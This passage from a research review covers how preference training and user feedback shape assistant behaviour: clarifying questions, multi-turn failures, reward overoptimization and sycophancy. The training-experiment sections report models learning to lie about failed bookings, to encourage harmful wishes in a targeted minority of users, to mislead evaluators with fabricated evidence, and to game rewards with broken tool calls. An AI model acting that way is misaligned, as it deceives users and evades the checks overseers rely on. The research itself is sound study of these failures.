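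Follow-ups were the only act that preference training made rarer in all three comparisons. In Mistral, DPO raised acknowledgements above the human rate and nearly doubled clarifications, though from a very low level. In Llama, PPO reduced the rates of the three acts by 7% on average, although clarifications rose.

Agreement with human timing fell for every act in both models, by an average of 39% in Llama after PPO. For Mistral, the change from SFT to DPO is within the margins of error of the individual kappas, so the steady decline across checkpoints is stronger evidence than the difference between the first and last.

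Much of the shortage of follow-up questions existed before post-training. Llama's base model asked them little more than half as often as people did, and DPO lowered the rate by about four more points. This result comes from one small model in one kind of conversation, but it suggests that preference training worsened an existing weakness.

### Why raters might prefer a guess

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models often fail to ask clarifying questions because of how developers collect preferences. Raters usually compare single replies, so they don't see the benefit of a question, which comes a turn later. The question looks incomplete, and they may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant.

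Suppose a user asks how many more paracetamol tablets they can take today. Of the people who send this message, 70% have taken none, and 30% have already had a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The assistant can assume the user has taken none, or ask. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, with 0.1 deducted if the user has to answer a question.

| Reply | Value after one turn | Value after two turns |
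|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Question | −0.1 | 0.9 |

A rater who judges only the first reply prefers the guess by 0.8, while one who sees the whole exchange prefers the question by 0.2. If these values are used as rewards and the model starts out asking half the time, optimization at strength 1 lowers the rate of asking to 31% in the first case and raises it to 55% in the second. At strength 5, the model asks 2% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

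Asking is not always better. If 95% of these users had taken nothing, guessing would score 0.95 on average, while asking would still score 0.9. That changes if a wrong dose counts as a harm instead of a zero, as it should here. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores assistants similarly. A model earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant, then loses points for the length of its messages and for questions that don't help.

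UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral's DPO, provides some evidence for the mechanism. In it, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. But the preference labels came from an AI model rather than people, and the figures include questions of every kind.

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy by simulating the user's answer to each clarifying question and labelling the question by whether the model's next reply was right. Training on these labels improved answers to short factual questions by 4–5% over standard labels, for three base models. This shows that taking the next turn into account helps, but not that human raters taught earlier models not to ask by judging single replies.

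People who rate single replies can still consider the next turn. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a labelling prompt that tells an AI judge to give credit for drawing out information that will help later in the conversation. OpenAI's 2022 instructions also favoured asking when a request was too confusing. The strength of the bias therefore depends on the instructions and on whether raters notice that something is missing. For example, a rater who never thinks of the cold remedy would value the guess at 1.

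### Instructions that arrive over several turns

Even if the assistant never asks, the user may supply the missing details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can put such details together in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one instruction, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, then gives the numbers in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would say 3 hours and then need to correct itself to 5.

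GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation, including any question the assistant had asked. The conversation ended when the assistant got the answer right or the pieces ran out. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces in one message as a list. They ran each test ten times on 15 models. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

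| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks when the pieces arrived separately. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when the pieces came in one list, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

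Laban and colleagues divide the loss into aptitude, a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of an instruction, and unreliability, the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability. GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, and its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24.

This division depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are measured. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those, an instruction that a model solves in two of ten runs gets the same aptitude and unreliability scores as one it solves in eight. The success rate can therefore fall sharply without changing the aptitude score. Still, the models could often solve the split problems, but users could not rely on them to do so.

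The researchers found that models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier attempts. Longer replies contained more assumptions. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those for the other models. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instructions at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 65, well short of the 93 it scored on the original instructions. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that warning the model to expect incomplete instructions improved scores by only about 1%.

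The single-turn mechanism would lead models to answer too early, but these results can't confirm that it is the cause. All 15 models were tested only after training had finished, and SFT examples that answer immediately could teach the same habit. Running the test on the public checkpoints of OLMo or Tülu would show at which training stage the performance loss appears. Training can evidently reduce the loss; *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes doing so by rewarding correct answers and justified abstention.

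### Models released since

The study won an award at that conference, although Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention concerns about its dated models in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*. Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

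*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) repeated the comparison on five models. The losses, in points out of 100, were 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These are absolute losses, so they are not comparable with the 39%. Even in points, GPT-4o lost about 28 in the original experiment but 19 here, probably because the settings and scoring differed. Comparing new models with the 2025 figures would therefore exaggerate their progress. Within this study, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, a real but modest improvement for two years of development.

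Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. They replaced each of those replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, compared with an average loss of nearly 19. Scores rose by 22 points on calls to software tools but fell by 13 on Python functions, presumably because some of the deleted replies contained useful code.

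*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds the loss both with and without document retrieval. It also identifies a second cause: splitting a question changes which documents a search returns.

### How often assistants ask

In these experiments the simulated user volunteered the missing information, so a model could do well without asking anything. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) tested whether models ask, using 1,740 opening messages from real users of OpenAI's models. When the benchmark called for a clarification or follow-up, models from 2024 and early 2025 made the expected one only about 2% of the time. Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. For example, it expects a clarifying question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", where a list of common causes would be a reasonable answer.

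The same researchers found that in chat logs, users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages and assistants in 2%. The comparison makes assistants look worse than they are, because users and assistants have different roles. In a separate dataset, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification 2% of the time, although their tasks were different.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information, in which the model could use a tool to question the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, after both had done much of the work by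 guessing at the missing information.

Asking the user questions generally helps. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on writing research reports from shortened requests, with and without the chance to question a simulated user. Asking questions brought the report closer to a target report in 74% of cases and moved it further away in 20%. The simulated user could see the target report, so its answers were probably more useful than those of a real person who is still working out what they want.

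## Training experiments that produce reward hacking

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from flawed feedback is to train one on it. The usual objection is that real people would not give such feedback.

### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward hacking grows as training continues. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies, then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

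The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under best-of-$N$ selection, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces $d$ inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In this setup, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

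*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of more preference data.

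These curves describe average scores, so they don't show how an over-optimized policy treats particular users.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied reward hacking with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained assistant. In each round, the assistant replied to simulated users, and another language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

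The researchers then updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but learns from single replies labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The updated assistant produced the conversations for the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
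|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Anything but news that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A good experience after the user did something risky | To leave out the risks and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

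In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. A false confirmation earned a good rating because the user rated the assistant before finding out that the booking had failed. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether it was all right to take medication from work and sell it, and the trained assistant called the plan clever.

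The original assistant behaved well in most of these situations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

### How the assistant singled out 2% of users

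At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy conversations because many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two groups of users and gave each user a short profile that the assistant could read. Some profiles suggested that the user was gullible or depended on the chatbot, and these "gameable" users rated harmful validation highly. The other profiles described independent people, who preferred sound advice.

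Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. The exact solution to the RLHF objective helps explain why, although KTO only approximates this kind of optimization. The solution applies to each message separately, and the message includes the user's profile, so the size of the gameable group doesn't appear in the formula.

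Suppose the assistant initially gives a harmful reply 1% of the time. Gameable users score that reply 5 points above the sound one, and everyone else scores it 5 points below. At optimization strength 1, the harmful rate rises to 60% for gameable users and falls to less than 0.01% for the others. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall rate rises only to 1.2%, so a developer who looked only at the average would probably see nothing wrong.

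If the assistant could not tell the groups apart, the harmful reply would score 4.8 points worse on average, and training would almost eliminate it. Seeing the user's context can therefore increase harm, because the same conditioning that lets a model give nurses technical answers and parents plain ones also lets it exploit a small group.

The assistant can also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In another experiment, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages, leaving only the rest of the conversation to distinguish them, the assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20%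 of those with the others.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often barely changed, even when all users in training were gameable. When 2% of users in the therapy conversations were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original assistant's. The tests' prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Reading the assistant's reasoning might not help much either. Williams and colleagues asked an assistant trained with 10% gameable users to reason before replying. In its reasoning, the assistant almost always defended the harmful reply as good for the user.

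### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed existing safety data, including HH-RLHF, into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when safety data made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the assistant's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

Before each round of training, they also had a model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to notice. In the therapy-talk and politics settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline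 ones it missed.

### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and risky choices don't reliably lead to good experiences. The simulated users also rated every reply, whereas most real users never rate any. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't establish how large that minority is or how consistently it would reward such replies.

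OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-known real case of training on user feedback, but Meta has published a controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot. Users gave this reaction to about one message in a thousand, but 100,000 of the million messages used for training had received one. The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted Love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

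| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 1 reaction per thousand messages to about 1.28. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so users and annotators evidently wanted somewhat different things. The replies became more cheerful, and reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

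The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Because of this correlation, training made the model prone to ending conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeated "bye" turn after turn, for example to a user typing gibberish.

Both versions trained on Love reactions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Many of the missing questions were probably stock phrases such as "How can I help you further?", but some were useful grounding acts. In one example, a user says they are unhappy. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on their mind, while the reply with the higher Love score asks no question and lists resources.

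Nothing in Meta's results resembles the extreme behaviour in the simulated experiments. Han and colleagues included a safety reward, and they don't report testing whether the model treated some users worse than others. As a rough estimate from their data, if 2% of users rewarded harmful validation and reacted as often as everyone else, they would supply about 2,000 of the 100,000 Love reactions. That may be enough for a model to learn from, but only if those users shared a cue visible to the model and often received harmful replies.

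A different reward can make a model ask too many questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

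Composer also learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the team had been discarding examples with broken calls. The team fixed this by counting them as failures. Despite these problems, training on user responses brought modest gains in a live test. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacks are harder to get away with in live use because people trying to get work done will notice them. This is reasonable for code, which often fails visibly, but less reassuring when someone asks the assistant to confirm a wrong dose of paracetamol, because they may be satisfied with the confirmation and not notice the error.

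Users' follow-up messages contain more information than a heart reaction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, using each user's next message as feedback on the reply before it. Scores rose on every benchmark tested, including ones for instruction-following and general knowledge. These benchmarks don't test how a model handles a user who is wrong. A follow-up such as "No, that's not right" could teach a model to fix real mistakes, but it could also teach it to give in when its answer was correct.

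### When evaluators can't check the answer

Paid evaluators are harder for a model to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about them. (HH-RLHF is an exception, since its crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages.) A model can still learn to exploit weaknesses that evaluators share, such as a lack of time.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program written by a 7-billion-parameter coding model, and they could run it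 on their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. They trained with PPO, then showed evaluators replies from before and after training without saying which was which.

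| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong replies that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when arguing for a wrong answer. The coding model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on them than before.

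The reading results are much weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the passages were cut during training to less than a tenth of their typical length. GPT-4o judged about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

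Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passage and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the task-specific reward.

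*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who point out that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power and that real raters often lack the time to check a long source. The raters' lack of time is a fair defence of a reward model that can't see the passage. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, which then has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

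The reading experiment still resembles a common situation in which a user leaves out information that an assistant needs. The model had to pick an answer and earned no reward for admitting that it couldn't know, so training favoured arguing confidently for a guess.

The programming result is more convincing. The critics found that training had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment came from two automatic tests, so it is evidence about rewarding what evaluators tend to check, and only indirectly about human feedback. The critics, one of whom, Carroll, co-led the simulated-user study, accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They object to using these experiments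 to estimate how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

### Training for warmth alone

The mathematical analysis of RLHF left open whether rewarding warmth towards one user could make a model less accurate with another. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested a related question without human feedback. They instructed GPT-4o to make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They then used SFT to train two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

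The experiment used no raters, reward model or reinforcement learning, so it isolates the effect of a warm style and can't show whether human feedback makes models warm.

The researchers tested the assistants on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The warm versions made more errors on all four, with the largest increase, 8.6 percentage points, on the medical questions. The average increase for plain questions was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract.

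The gap depended on the user's message. When the user also expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. A message saying that the user's back is killing them and that they remember the paracetamol limit as 8 grams would contain both.

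Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

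The most informative control was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. Asking the models to be warm in a system prompt, without any training, also reduced accuracy, but less strongly and less consistently.

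It is less clear why warmth reduces accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the association from human conversation, where people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths. Alternatively, earlier preference training may have rewarded warmth over correctness, and the new fine-tuning may have strengthened that tendency. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all five models had already been trained as assistants. Giving base models the same warm and cold training would help distinguish them.

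Meta's experiment suggests how human feedback could lead to the same problem. Training on Love reactions made the chatbot's tone more positive, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. But Han and colleagues did not report whether the chatbot became more likely to accept users' false beliefs. Asking Meta's three versions the warmth study's questions would test this directly.

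## Tests of released assistants with user profiles, memory and pressure

Researchers chose the reward in the training experiments, but most people use released assistants, whose developers combined many datasets and rewards and published few details about them. Researchers can still test how these assistants respond to user context by sending the same question with and without a cue and comparing the replies.

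Such a comparison measures the effect of the cue but can't trace that effect to RLHF. The model's training is the same in both conditions, and its replies could look the same whether it learned to follow the cue from pretraining text, SFT examples or raters' choices. Yao and colleagues, for instance, found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt. Comparing two products, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because they may differ at every stage of training. Chat apps can also add hidden instructions that are absent when a researcher uses the model through its API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes running one benchmark both ways to measure the difference.

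### A profile placed before the question

In the last part of *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 3,298 test messages, or probes, for 953 invented people. Each probe makes one claim and is designed to elicit unwarranted agreement through a tactic such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. For example, a warehouse worker who distrusts doctors might insist that 8 grams of paracetamol a day has never hurt anyone.

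The researchers sent the probes under 13 conditions that differed only in the text before the probe, and scored the replies with the grader from their audit of preference data. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with sending the probe alone.

| Text before the probe | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person the probe was written for | +6.97 |
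| The same profile, then 32,000 tokens of that person's conversation | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then 32,000 tokens of technical questions and answers | +2.42 |
| Conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Technical questions and answers only | −1.45 |

The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. With no added text, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% and averaged roughly 22%, so the profile raised the average by about a third.

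A stranger's profile made little difference, so a user's profile seems to matter because it fits the claim. The fit may make the claim more believable, or it may make disagreement seem more like criticism of the person. Sometimes a profile could be fair evidence, for example if it confirms an illness the user mentions. The researchers fixed each claim's validity label in advance, so agreeing with a claim could count as a failure even when the profile made agreement more reasonable.

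Intervening text weakened the profile's effect. The profile added 3.87 points when technical text followed it, compared with the same text alone, and 1.82 points when the person's own conversation followed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a profile further back in the context may have less influence, and that the conversation may already reveal much of what the profile contains. A memory system that inserts a user summary just before each new message would resemble the condition with the largest effect.

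The user's attitude had a larger effect than the profile. With no added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of probes from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. The profile's effect was almost the same for high and medium stakes.

The models could have learned this habit either from human raters, who showed a similar pattern in the audits, or during pretraining, because people also avoid contradicting stubborn people in ordinary writing.

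The researchers describe this experiment as a stress test. Its personas are synthetic and its probes are built to provoke agreement, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users receive such replies.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used context from real people in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student kept to one continuous conversation and sent 90 messages on average.

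The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every case. A reply counted as agreement sycophancy only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversation as context, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that conversation. Changes are in percentage points.

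| Model | Rate with no context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate to roughly 75%, a much larger effect than any in Meta's experiment. This is surprising because any student might have faced these dilemmas, and in Meta's test a profile unrelated to the claim had little effect. The most likely explanation is that the memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, developers could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction, without retraining the model or deleting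 its memory.

Even irrelevant conversations, in this case synthetic chats about facts and writing tasks, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figure is less reliable because the model produced nonsense with more than half of these chats, which the researchers had to exclude. Meta's technical text slightly lowered the rate, so the effect of a long context may depend on its content or on the model. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either kind of user context, but its starting rate was higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

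Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, the extent to which a reply reflects the user's viewpoint. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes. Each student compared two replies, one written with their conversation as context and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how similar each was to their own politics.

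On average, context made no significant difference, but replies moved towards the student's views when the model could infer them correctly. Students rated the inference at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with no inference, a very accurate one was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a point for GPT 4.1 Mini and just under half a point for Claude.

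Agreement with the user's conduct rose even when the context contained nothing about the user, while political mirroring required information about them. Mirroring is also harder to call a failure, because someone who asks for one policy idea may be glad to get one they would support. But if every answer fits their politics, they will rarely see the other side's proposals.

### Flattery compared with human advice

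Jain and colleagues took their method for judging advice from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for what its developers call social sycophancy. The benchmark builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image people want to preserve in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by affirming them or avoiding anything that would challenge them, even if the user has stated no belief that could be checked.

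Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority judgment of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure.

| Behaviour | People | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 22% | 72% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 21% | 84% |
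| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 60% | 88% |

These gaps depend on which people provide the baseline. In a second set of 2,000 posts by people whom the Reddit forum had judged to be at fault, the baseline is the top-voted comment on each post. On average, the models protected the writer's face 46 percentage points more often than those comments did. But popular comments on that forum tend to be blunt, and a friend giving advice in private would probably be gentler. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation can be appropriate and that Reddit reflects mainly Western and American norms.

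Their best test presents both sides of a conflict, so it doesn't need the human baseline. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked each model for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models' verdicts cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

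A model with unusual moral views would still side with one party, so this result is hard to explain as a difference in values. But some of the 48% may come from how the stories were retold. A retold version can leave out facts that made the narrator look bad, and a careful reader who saw only that version might also find the narrator not at fault.

The one-word verdict also misses some of the behaviour. When GPT-5 could answer freely, it accepted both parties' framing in 81% of conflicts, even though it cleared both in only 22%. People who ask an assistant about an argument with their partner usually get a free-form answer, not a one-word verdict.

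Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in three preference datasets. Of the preferred replies to requests for advice, 38% validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% avoided direct guidance, compared with 54%. Acceptance of the user's framing did not differ significantly. Optimization could amplify these small differences, so preference training could have caused some of the validation. The differences don't explain why models accept users' framing so often. Yang and colleagues compared training stages on the same benchmark and found that most of the increase in flattery came during SFT.

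A model can score low on tests of factual sycophancy and still be socially sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini was the least socially sycophantic model and GPT-4o one of the most, the reverse of an earlier ranking based on factual rebuttals. Training a model to keep its answer when a user objects may therefore leave its flattery unchanged.

### Questions and assertions

Assistants can reply differently to the same idea depending on whether the user asks about it or asserts it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Ask Don’t Tell*. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions. The assertions varied in how certain they sounded, whether they answered yes or no, and whether they began with "I" or "the user".

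GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 versions ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply for flattery, excessive agreement and three related behaviours. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to assertions scored about 24 percentage points higher. Among assertions, scores were lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs ("I believe that...") and highest for convictions ("I am convinced that..."). De Marez and colleagues found a similar effect of certainty on factual answers.

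Part of the gap between questions and assertions follows from the definition of sycophancy, because a neutral question contains no opinion for a model to agree with. The comparison between beliefs and convictions doesn't have this problem, but its effect was much smaller. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether phrasing changed the accuracy of the replies.

Based on this result, Dubois and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by telling the model to turn the user's assertion into a question and answer that instead. Their published estimates imply that this cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 62%. The reduction was about 81% when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model saw only the question, and about 46% when the model was told not to be sycophantic.

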